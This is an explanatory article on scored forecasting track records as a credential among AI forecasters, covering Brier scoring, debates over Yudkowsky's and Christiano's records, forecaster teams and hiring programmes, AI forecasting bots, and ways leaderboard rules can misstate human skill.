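# Public forecasting track records as a credential in AI forecasting

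## What a scored forecasting record is and why AI commentators are asked to keep one

A scored forecasting track record is a set of someone's predictions, each with a probability and clear rules for judging the outcome. It must include enough predictions for the score to be meaningful. The predictions might be about when an AI system will pass a particular exam, or how much a company will spend on training a system. People who forecast or comment on AI progress often urge one another to build such records in public. A good record serves as a credential, giving others a reason to believe or hire the forecaster.

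A prediction can be graded only once it has been resolved, meaning that someone has ruled on whether the event happened, under rules fixed beforehand. "AI will soon change everything" is too vague to resolve, but "An AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025" is specific enough. Two prominent AI researchers once staked some of their reputation on almost exactly that question.

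### How the grading works

The usual grade is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The record is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives a figure of 0.086, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, for superforecasters, who earned that title through top accuracy in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments or on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of his research.

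Good Judgment Open uses a doubled scale, from 0 to 2. It adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", so the same 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't (Honner 2023, *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*). This method also works for questions with more than two answers, such as which of four COVID-19 vaccines would prove most effective, an example from University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. All Brier scores below use the scale from 0 to 1.

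Squaring the error gives forecasters the best expected score when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the last term depends on q, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying so and 0.25 from exaggerating to 90%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Many rules that seem natural lack it. *Scores FAQ*, a help page from Metaculus, another large forecasting site, gives an example in which forecasters score the probability they gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, stating the true 17% scores 0.72 on average, and stating 5% scores 0.80.

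Calibration, a separate virtue, means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, so no single event can show it. Commoncog, a business blog, points out that people who hear "70% chance of rain" and stay dry tend to write off the weatherman, though a good weatherman's 70% forecasts should be followed by a dry day three times in ten. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, gets a better score of 0.09 and is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

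What a record contains depends on where the forecaster keeps it:

- Metaculus averages a user's score over the life of each question and reports how far it beat chance and how far it beat other users. It works from the logarithm of the probability, where Good Judgment Open works from the square.
- Manifold is a market where users trade on outcomes in play money, so the record is profit.
- Good Judgment Open keeps Brier scores and, according to the comparison in *Forecasting rules and their flaws*, sets them against the community's.
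- A personal log holds whatever its owner wrote down (ideally a date, a claim, a probability and the result), with nobody else checking.

Platform scores also have faults. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper.

### Pundits without scores

People first demanded forecasting records from political experts and newspaper columnists. Over many years, Tetlock gathered about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists on questions such as whether inflation would rise or war would break out in Korea. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a formula that always predicted more of the same.

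The average combined two groups of forecasters with different results. Tetlock called them "hedgehogs" and "foxes", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, apply it everywhere and often call events certain or impossible. They did much worse than random guessing. Foxes, who draw on many sources and often say "maybe", showed real but modest foresight. Forecasters' politics, qualifications and access to secret information made no such difference.

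Nobody could have learned this from the experts' ordinary commentary. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, a later piece in the same online exchange at Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock complain that pundits appear to make bold claims but hardly ever do, because vague wording and elaborate conditions keep them from being proved wrong. A tournament removes that protection by giving everyone the same question with the same deadline. In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had five teams compete to forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team found its superforecasters in that competition, and they typically stayed near the top the following year, which they would not have done by luck alone.

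Tournaments can identify accurate forecasters, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that many people would care. He had wanted a way to score pundits for some time, and an early Overcoming Bias post, *Keeping score*, took up his call and imagined ratings like those of eBay merchants. But in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he reported that the firms he approached about internal prediction markets usually accepted that the markets were cheap and accurate, and still didn't want them. A reporter had also told him that a Washington media company dropped a large project on pundits' records because readers weren't interested.

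Hanson argued that forecasts mostly serve purposes other than accuracy. Audiences like to affiliate with impressive people who hold attractive positions. Academics are rewarded for mastering difficult tools. Managers need to look inspiring and hold together the coalition behind a project, and a record of accurate doubts gets in the way. If that is right, better scoring technology changes little by itself. Hanson compared this to punctuality: in some cultures people kept arriving late long after clocks became reliable, because nobody thought less of them for it. He thought track records would matter once people were respected less for having bad ones. He also wanted it to be shameful to disagree in public and then refuse a fair bet, because bets force both parties to define their disagreement and leave a clear record of who was right.

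Gardner and Tetlock largely agreed, and described the pundit's incentives. A famous columnist who enters a fair contest and does badly will damage their reputation. Even one who does fairly well may damage it, since they are unlikely to beat their own readers by much and may do worse than a simple extrapolation. Their reputation stays intact only if the result matches their followers' idealized image of them. An unknown, by contrast, has everything to gain. A missing record therefore doesn't necessarily show incompetence, because a competent and famous person has much the same reason to stay out.

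John Cochrane, a finance professor, defended the hedgehogs. He argued that people in an economy know the theories about it and react to one another, so anyone who tries to track every influence ends up in a muddle. Hedgehogs, in his view, offer a few sound principles and a sense of what tends to follow, other things being equal. Gardner and Tetlock took this to mean that hedgehogs might do well at conditional forecasts ("if the government adopts this policy, expect that result"), which Tetlock's questions had not tested. They found the idea reasonable but very hard to check, because the policy a government enacts is never quite the one the expert had in mind, and the expert can always protest that the condition was not met. They thought more of a different defence, that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the spectacular correct predictions but also raise many false alarms. Whether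 the correct predictions justify the false alarms is a value judgement that can't be made from a Brier score, which weights every question equally.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Warnings about AI naturally attract hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea. In May 2022, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) made a forceful case for scored forecasting records on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI risk. The pseudonymous post set four requirements for anyone who wants a forecaster's prestige. The forecasts must be recorded before the event and worded clearly enough for people to agree whether it happened. They must include probabilities, since nobody can check calibration without numbers. There must also be enough of them to rule out a fluke or a cherry-picked success.

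The post criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued since the 2000s that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had been mocking forecasters on Metaculus after the site's community prediction, the combined forecast of its users, moved years earlier on a question about an early form of general AI. He wrote that he had seen such shifts coming long before, but he had posted no probability distribution of his own to compare with theirs. He also claimed to have done better than Hanson in their 2008 "FOOM" debate about whether a single AI project could improve itself fast enough to overtake the world. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who warns of trouble every month and takes credit when a crash arrives.

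Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky was right on the substance, because DeepMind's Gato, the system that prompted the jump in the Metaculus forecast, only combined components that had already been published. A forecaster on the question explained the jump differently. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build one system that did that particular mix of tasks, and when Gato removed that doubt, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. If others reasoned the same way, some of the forecasters' apparent slowness came from attention to the question's exact terms.

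Yudkowsky replied that he had in fact made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, implying that it would move again, and a month later it did. Eli Tyre answered that this was the problem, because if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it. Another commenter noted that it was safe to guess the forecast would shift by five years within three years. The predicted date on Metaculus's main general-AI question went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and later to 2038.

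The 2008 debate is no easier to score. One commenter recalled that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, well before it could use ordinary human writing, and large language models proved that wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall. But Yudkowsky had pictured a very small team taking over the world, whereas AI development had become a business of billion-dollar projects. Two informed people can read the same transcript and disagree about who won, which is why Jotto999 wanted numbers.

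Yudkowsky had withheld dates and probabilities because he considered it cognitively harmful to name particular years and feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also worried that such dates would affect other people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Jotto999 was unpersuaded, arguing that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, that an untested intuition may be stupid too, and that Yudkowsky's public writing was not reassuring anyway. The first answer is the strongest. Someone who is very unsure can state a very wide range, which tells readers how unsure they are.

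Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a better argument in his defense, complaining that critics used "track record" in two senses. Sometimes they meant a long series of scored forecasts, which they said Yudkowsky lacked, and sometimes any evidence of how his past statements had turned out, which they said was poor. Critics who require scored forecasts before giving Yudkowsky credit should not rely on looser evidence to blame him. Jotto999 replied that when someone suggests he has been anticipating things well, others may fairly point to things he seems to have got wrong, even if they can't be scored.

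Bensinger and Jotto999 mostly agreed about the strict sense, and Bensinger also wished that everyone in those early debates had written down more probabilities. They disagreed about how much those probabilities would be worth. Bensinger guessed that a hundred scored predictions about narrow AI benchmarks would supply between 1% and 10% of the evidence for judging someone's thinking about general AI. Jotto999 clearly put the share higher, partly because he expected people with good calibration on three-year questions to be more likely to do well on thirty-year ones. Jotto999 thought a newcomer could earn a hearing on AI timelines either as a good general forecaster who studies the field or as an expert in the field who starts making proper forecasts and builds up a calibration chart.

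### What one bet is worth

Yudkowsky did put a probability on one forecast. In late 2021 he and Christiano argued about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental models that had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. A Manifold market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

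Under Bayes' rule, an onlooker should multiply the odds between the two men by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Here that ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and he would have risen from 50% to 52%. Christiano had calculated this in advance in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

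The bet was therefore always likely to provide very little evidence. On average, it would have shifted the odds by 0.04 bits in Christiano's favour if his 8% was the right probability, or by 0.05 bits in Yudkowsky's favour if his 16% was right. An onlooker would need twenty or more independent bets of this kind before expecting the odds to double. Both men also had poor Brier scores, 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano. A person who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored much better.

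Even the factor of two is an upper limit, because it assumes that each man's percentage reflected his whole view of AI, when each had thought about the question for a few hours. A commenter suggested a factor of 1.05, which would leave the onlooker at 51% to 49%, and Christiano accepted that 2 to 1 was unreasonable as a recommendation. He expected the result to be "mostly noise", he wrote in a comment under Jotto999's post. The result also depended on luck in which problems were set. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI system had solved. A factor near 1.05 seems about right.

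The two men had also struggled to find something to bet on that they clearly disagreed about and that would resolve in time. They settled on a question about school mathematics, which Christiano thought had little bearing on their deeper differences. He added that it is easier to taunt someone over a lost bet than to boast about winning one. This complicates Hanson's remedy, because some people who decline to bet are not evading but have looked hard for a fair question and failed to find one.

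### Scoring people who never signed up

Most influential AI commentators have neither a Metaculus profile nor a list of bets. In March 2026, a LessWrong user proposed scoring them anyway, through a public website that would combine forecasts from Metaculus, Good Judgment and Manifold with predictions from interviews, posts and podcasts. Anyone could submit a prediction, and a moderator would check it. Readers could then look up a famous researcher or a laboratory employee and see their full history. The user argued that commentators currently benefit from being vague, while those who make definite predictions bear all the risk.

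The scheme answers Gardner and Tetlock's point about famous pundits, who could no longer protect themselves by declining to take part. To do this, it relaxes the 2022 requirements. Podcast remarks seldom include probabilities or clear terms, so the site would either make them precise afterwards or let judges decide roughly whether the speaker was right and note how uncertain they were. This would allow the same kind of dispute as the one over who won the 2008 debate. Submitters would also choose which remarks to enter, and would probably favor embarrassing ones because people tend to remember those.

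The proposer worried that track records would encourage deference. If readers rely heavily on reputations, forecasters will start to adjust their views towards whoever has the best record, others will adjust towards them, and apparent agreement among many experts may rest on the reasoning of one or two. Someone could even build a good record, gain influence and then be badly wrong when it matters most. As a safeguard, the proposer suggested listing only "inside views", meaning what a person concludes from their own reasoning before considering what others think. The proposer admitted that this might complicate things, and it surely would, since few people who give a date for advanced AI in an interview could say how much of their estimate came from other people.

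## Cases: how forecasters have built records and how employers use them

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters that uses its scores to market its services to clients. Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland made up its team on CSET-Foretell, a site for questions about technology and security that a Georgetown University think tank set up and that was later renamed INFER. The team's results were reported as relative scores, meaning a forecaster's score minus that of other forecasters on the same questions, where lower is better. According to Samotsvety's own page, the team came first in 2020 with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889.

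The team also beat the site's own paid "Pro Forecasters", who scored −0.267 in 2021. This was a good result, though the Pros were less select than their name suggests. Pineda (2021), in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*, describes them as 50 people, most of whom had been very active in the first season and scored highly on at least ten questions.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called Samotsvety "around twice as good as the next-best team" in relative Brier score, and Samotsvety quotes him on its front page. Relative scores measure the difference from the crowd's average, so a team can be "twice as good" with only slightly less error. Suppose the crowd averages a Brier score of 0.20, the best team 0.16 and the runner-up 0.18. The best team's relative score of −0.04 is twice the runner-up's −0.02, but its squared error is only 11% lower. If the runner-up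 had scored 0.199, the best team would have been "forty times as good" with the same score of 0.16.

Samotsvety's real figures show the same oddity. The ratio fell from nearly 15 in 2020 to under 4 in 2021, while the gap between the two teams almost tripled. Neither ratio is two, so Alexander may have been looking at an earlier leaderboard. The gap is too wide for the scores to be averages, because Brier scores can't differ by more than 2 even on a doubled scale. They must be running totals, which can grow as a team answers more questions.

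Scores are easier to compare on Good Judgment Open, which shows each user's score beside a median. Sempere's score is 0.206 and the median is 0.29 on the site's doubled scale, equivalent to 0.103 and 0.145 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table converts some other members' scores in the same way.

| Member | Brier score | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Mann | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.63 |
| Misha Yagudin | 0.093 | 0.138 | 0.67 |
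| Nuño Sempere | 0.103 | 0.145 | 0.71 |
| Vidur Kapur | 0.138 | 0.186 | 0.74 |
| Eli Lifland | 0.115 | 0.151 | 0.76 |

Kapur and Mann are both superforecasters, but Kapur's score is worse than the median score on the questions Mann answered. They answered different questions, and Kapur's were evidently harder. The ratio of a forecaster's score to the median on the same questions is more informative, and all twelve members who list one beat their median by 18% to 37%.

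The page is a collective CV that lists each person's placings beside their degrees and jobs, and it has some of a CV's weaknesses. Most of the profiles date from May 2023. The linked leaderboards require an account, so the group supplies a screenshot. One passage lists the three team members as 5th, 6th and 7th individually in 2020, but Lifland's profile lists him as first that season. The group does volunteer that its fourth place on another site, Insight Prediction, came from a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

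### Lifland's account of himself

Lifland's profile mentions a first and a second place in Metaculus tournaments and links to a longer account of his record, which he wrote in 2022 after a little over two years of forecasting. That account is a good model for anyone who wants to publish a record.

He ranked first overall on INFER and ninth on Metaculus, but he attributed the Metaculus rank to trying to forecast nearly every question for about a year. He was roughly level with the community prediction at the time questions closed. He was pleased to have beaten the median on Good Judgment Open, but warned that the margin was "a bit inflated" because tips from other forecasters had sometimes led him to questions where the crowd looked very wrong. On Manifold, he turned 1,000 units of play money into 8,420, and some of his biggest profits came from moving basketball markets into line with real-money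 betting odds.

He also checked his calibration, which was good on yes-or-no questions. His ranges on questions about quantities were too narrow, and too many outcomes landed in the far tails. He repeatedly underestimated COVID waves, and lost 212 points on Metaculus by betting as heavily as the site allowed that US deaths would take a long time to reach a million.

His results on AI were more ordinary. He came 70th of 146 in a 2022 contest on the Hypermind platform, and 15th in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which he thought "not great" given how few people had answered each question. In that tournament he extrapolated counts of research papers but forgot that they vary by season. He and the crowd also badly underestimated how fast language models would improve on MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.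 He thought he had neglected the easy gains that would follow the surge of interest after GPT-3, and how quickly models had mastered earlier language benchmarks.

These misses led Lifland to move his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, which was still eight years too late. He also moved his median for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, from about 2060 to about 2050. A reader argued that if the errors all ran in one direction, Lifland should expect human-level AI sooner. Lifland agreed only in part, because he thought a few surprising results did not justify a large change.

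In 2025 Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. A commenter then urged him to update his 2022 post about his forecasting record, because communicating it better would make him and *AI 2027* "more credible". An update might do that, but the 2022 post supports the scenario less than its headline ranks suggest. Lifland placed best on general questions and COVID. On AI he finished nearer the middle of the field, and his most serious mistakes were about the speed of progress, though he underestimated it.

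### Cotra's log

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines was Lifland's starting point. Her record is a personal log, much smaller than his and entirely about AI. In December 2024 she answered eleven questions about the coming year in a survey run by the group Sage, and a year later she graded her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% a week after she registered her forecast. Her worst miss was on the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue, which she expected to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion. Her errors were the reverse of those people usually attribute to forecasters, which are underestimating progress on benchmarks and overestimating practical use.

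A leaderboard would have recorded her miss but not her later analysis of it. She first thought she had misread the question as asking about revenue over the whole year, which did come to about $17 billion and would have made her forecast almost exactly right. Then she realized that she had multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth rate, so that explanation didn't hold. She now suspects that the baseline was too low and that the true figure for 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If so, her growth rate was only somewhat too low.

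Cotra then registered forecasts for the end of 2026, some much easier to grade than others. Her forecast for annualized revenue, with a median of $110 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion, is easy to grade. She also listed five tasks that AI probably would manage by then, such as organizing a child's birthday party, and five that it probably wouldn't, such as organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She is about 80% confident in each of these ten predictions, so she expects about eight to be right. She will rely on the judgement of well-informed friends for those that are expensive to test.

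Her forecast of a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research is the hardest to resolve. She defines near-full automation as the leading company being able to fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. The forecast has a date, a probability and a threshold, but no company will fire all its technical staff to test it.

### What paid forecasting requires

Organizations that pay people to forecast have fairly definite entry rules, and most start from a scored record. Metaculus recruits its Pro Forecasters, who work on projects for outside clients, from users with at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects and at least a year's experience. It ranks candidates on a weighted average of three leaderboards, two for accuracy and one for comments explaining users' forecasts. Candidates must do well on all three and be willing to disagree politely with their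 peers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger* describes an earlier rule for Metaculus Pros that required a score in the top 2% of users. Schoenegger had made about 6,000 forecasts on Metaculus in roughly a year and a half. Pros are still far above the minimum. In July 2026 Metaculus reported that every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions and the median Pro more than 900, and estimated that all of them had at some point ranked in the top 0.1%.

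The superforecaster title works similarly, except that a company owns it. Warren Hatch wrote *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* for Good Judgment, which has registered "Superforecaster" as a trademark and objects to people using it for anyone who forecasts well. Candidates must forecast on at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open before the company will consider them.

Good Judgment selects superforecasters each autumn, according to its recruitment page as quoted by a commenter on Manifold. The company looks most closely at average accuracy per closed question, but it also judges comments and collegiality. Those it picks serve three months' probation. The quotation appears under the market *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*, where bettors gave its creator, Bayesian, a 23% chance. Another commenter there, who hinted at recent experience of the selection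 process, thought the title of superforecaster was about as hard to earn as a large profit on Manifold.

A record made on one site can be used on another. The RAND Forecasting Initiative offered 10 to 15 places on INFER to newcomers who had shown skill on sites such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open (*Pro Forecasters*). It paid $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours' work, which at $20 to $25 an hour was a sideline for most people. INFER's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*, still admitted a few outsiders with proven records in its 2025 season.

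### Hedge funds, AI labs and prestige

Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, uses forecasting contests to recruit for jobs other than forecasting. Metaculus' *Bridgewater Contest* ran from 12 January to 13 March 2026 with $30,000 in prizes, and its organizers reported that the previous contest had led to "multiple offers" for top forecasters. The contest required no experience and could lead to interviews, which entrants had to pass to get a job or internship. Two months of forecasts is a much more limited record than Metaculus or Good Judgment would accept.

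Bridgewater also ran a separate challenge in 2026, *Submit Your Forecast*, which invited the best entrants to defend their predictions in a live debate. It offered $25,000 to each of five winners, and possible jobs afterwards. Bridgewater names Nick Hamilton as a past winner who became an investment associate. The fund evidently wants to see how well people argue for their forecasts as well as how often they are right.

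AI companies are hiring forecasters too. The recruiter Mercor advertised for "elite superforecasters" to help an unnamed AI lab improve its systems' long-range reasoning and prediction. It particularly wanted people affiliated with organizations such as the Good Judgment Project, the RAND initiative and the International Institute of Forecasters. Affiliation with either of the first two suggests a scored record, but the International Institute of Forecasters is a scholarly society, so membership shows interest in forecasting more than skill at it.

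Outside paid forecasting, the evidence that records get people jobs comes mostly from biographies. Two of the three sample Pros that Metaculus introduces to clients are Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a former research fellow at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The three biographies describe the Pros' employers and subjects at some length but give no scores. Several Samotsvety members have worked at forecasting or policy organizations, but their profiles don't show whether their scores got them the jobs or whether the same ability and interests led to both.

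Newcomers hear that forecasting will help their careers. For example, an effective altruism opportunities board lists Metaculus's *Horizon Scanning Tournament* under "building career capital". The tournament runs until January 2036, so anyone who needs a credential soon would need to check which questions resolve early.

### When the bots are nearly as good

All these rules assume that accurate forecasters are scarce, which is ceasing to be true. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported the results of the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. People took the top two places, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Luck plays a large part in a contest that short. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

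Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while the contest was still running, reports that by 20 August a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which ten Pros and the ten best bots answer the same questions without the bots seeing the Pros' forecasts. It combines each side into a team. In the second quarter of 2025 the Pros led by 20 points a question, which on a yes-or-no question means giving roughly 22% more probability to whatever happened. In spring 2026 they led by 1.25 points over 99 questions. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval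 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer. Neither of the 2026 leads was statistically significant. The best individual forecasters still have an edge over the bots, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

Good Judgment disputes that AI has caught up with its superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses human forecasts from 2024, statistically adjusted for comparison with bots answering newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. These are fair criticisms of that benchmark, and the institute warns that the adjustment grows less reliable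 with time. They apply much less to Metaculus's contests, where humans and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment can still reply that Metaculus's Pro forecasters are not superforecasters, but few employers will care about the distinction.

Employers are likely to care about the price of a forecast. Astral Codex Ten describes paying $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, and estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An employer who only wants probabilities on questions that resolve within weeks to a few years now has little reason to pay for a forecaster's track record.

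A record can still help an employer like Bridgewater, which wants people who reason well and will give them other work. It may also help when the job involves deciding what to ask. Hatch calls writing good questions "the part no leaderboard measures", which is a reason to value experienced forecasters but not to choose them by score alone.

Nobody can tell how much of the work behind a new record was done by a person, which is also a problem. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. A high rank earned in 2026 may mostly show that someone runs a good bot. That is a useful skill, but it differs from the one Samotsvety demonstrated with its scores from 2020 and 2021, which are now several years old.

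Alexander once wrote of Samotsvety that if tournaments exist to find out whom to trust, "the science has spoken". In 2026 he asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. His own movement had recently put much of its money and effort into bringing about such a treaty. He admitted to an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably outside what the forecasters were good at.

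## Theory: how scoring rules and leaderboards can misstate skill

A score can mislead even on questions that suit the forecaster. Sempere and Lawsen, who explained this in most detail, looked in 2021 for ways to improve a score without forecasting any better, and found several. They were not reacting to poor results of their own. One of them was in the top 50 on Metaculus at the time, and Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists members of Sempere's group in the first four places of INFER's all-time ranking.

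### Choosing the questions

A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q, and says so, expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). That is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event that is 95% certain, so a low average may only mean easy questions. If someone's average is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% will, on average, make it worse, even if they know the probability exactly. They protect their record by skipping these questions. A forecast between 40% and 60% worsens their average whatever happens, because the error is more than 0.4 either way, which gives a score above 0.4², or 0.16.

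Relative scores reduce the incentive to avoid hard questions, since those are hard for the crowd too. But a forecaster with a good relative average still has an incentive to skip questions that the crowd has nearly right. If the crowd says 5% and the forecaster knows that the event is impossible, saying 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, or 0.005 on the doubled scale. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters usually beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so this perfect forecast would worsen their average.

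The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer the same questions. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest scoring each unanswered question as if the forecaster had entered the community's median. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023), researchers usually adjust scores for question difficulty. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, recommend item response models, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together.

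Metaculus has fixed the problem of selective answering in its tournaments, but not on its Peer Accuracy leaderboard. Tournaments rank entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, a relative measure where higher is better. A skipped question counts as zero, so anyone who expects to beat the other entrants gains by answering. The leaderboard still uses an average. According to Metaculus's *Medals FAQ*, the site divides the total by 30 for users with less than 30 questions' worth of forecasts. This makes it hard to win a medal with one lucky guess, but users can still pick 30 favourable questions and skip the rest.

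RAND's site, INFER's successor, had looser rules. Users chose their questions and could quit one partway, after which that question stopped counting (RAND, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024). RAND has since closed the site but keeps its leaderboards in a permanent archive, so people can still cite those ranks.

### Answering everything

Point totals, by contrast, reward answering as many questions as possible. In 2021 Metaculus ranked its users by points, which they seldom lost unless they were both confident and wrong. One of the two authors estimated that a newcomer who copied the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. The two also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction. Volume may also explain Lifland's ninth place, which he attributed to answering nearly every question.

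Even under a relative score, a user can gain by copying other forecasters. Suppose two users say 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, enters their average of 40%. If the event happens, the first two have squared errors of 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the copier's is 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.20 and the copier's is 0.16. The copier beats their average by 0.04 either way, because squaring penalizes the spread between their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen proved that copying the average gives this advantage whenever the other forecasts differ.

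The proof requires a comparison with the mean of other people's scores. Good Judgment Open runs on software from Cultivate Labs, which instead compares each user with the median score, according to the formula that Schuler and colleagues set out. On a yes-or-no question, the user with the median forecast also gets the median score, so someone who copies that forecast earns zero, the same as someone who doesn't forecast.

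Metaculus compares users with the mean, so they can score well by copying the community prediction. To counter this, it hides that prediction at the start of many tournament questions and sometimes gives that period extra weight. Its Baseline Accuracy leaderboard still rewards volume, because it adds up points earned against a 50-50 guess. A user who copies a well-calibrated crowd at 80% can expect 28 points a question, or about 8,300 over 300 questions. A user who is justifiably 95% sure on 100 questions can expect only about 7,100. Metaculus says this medal is for accurate predictions on *many* questions, so anyone who reads the rank as accuracy alone is misreading it.

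### Questions that end early

Good Judgment Open averages a user's score over the days a question stays open. If the event happens early, the question closes, and a few days of forecasts count as heavily as a full year's would have.

Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen at all, in which case the question resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster forecasts a probability of x for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened by then, 0% for the remaining fifty weeks.

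- If the event happens (10%), the question lasted two weeks and the score is (1 − x)².
- If it doesn't (90%), the error of x² applies to only two weeks out of 52, and the score is (2/52)x².

The expected score is 0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9(2/52)x², which is lowest at x = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. The rule is far from proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.081 for saying so and 0.026, less than a third as much, for saying 74%.

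The incentive grows as the early window shrinks. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen give a best answer of 99.86%, but they put 1 in their formula where 0.01 belongs. The corrected answer is about 88%, which is still a large distortion.

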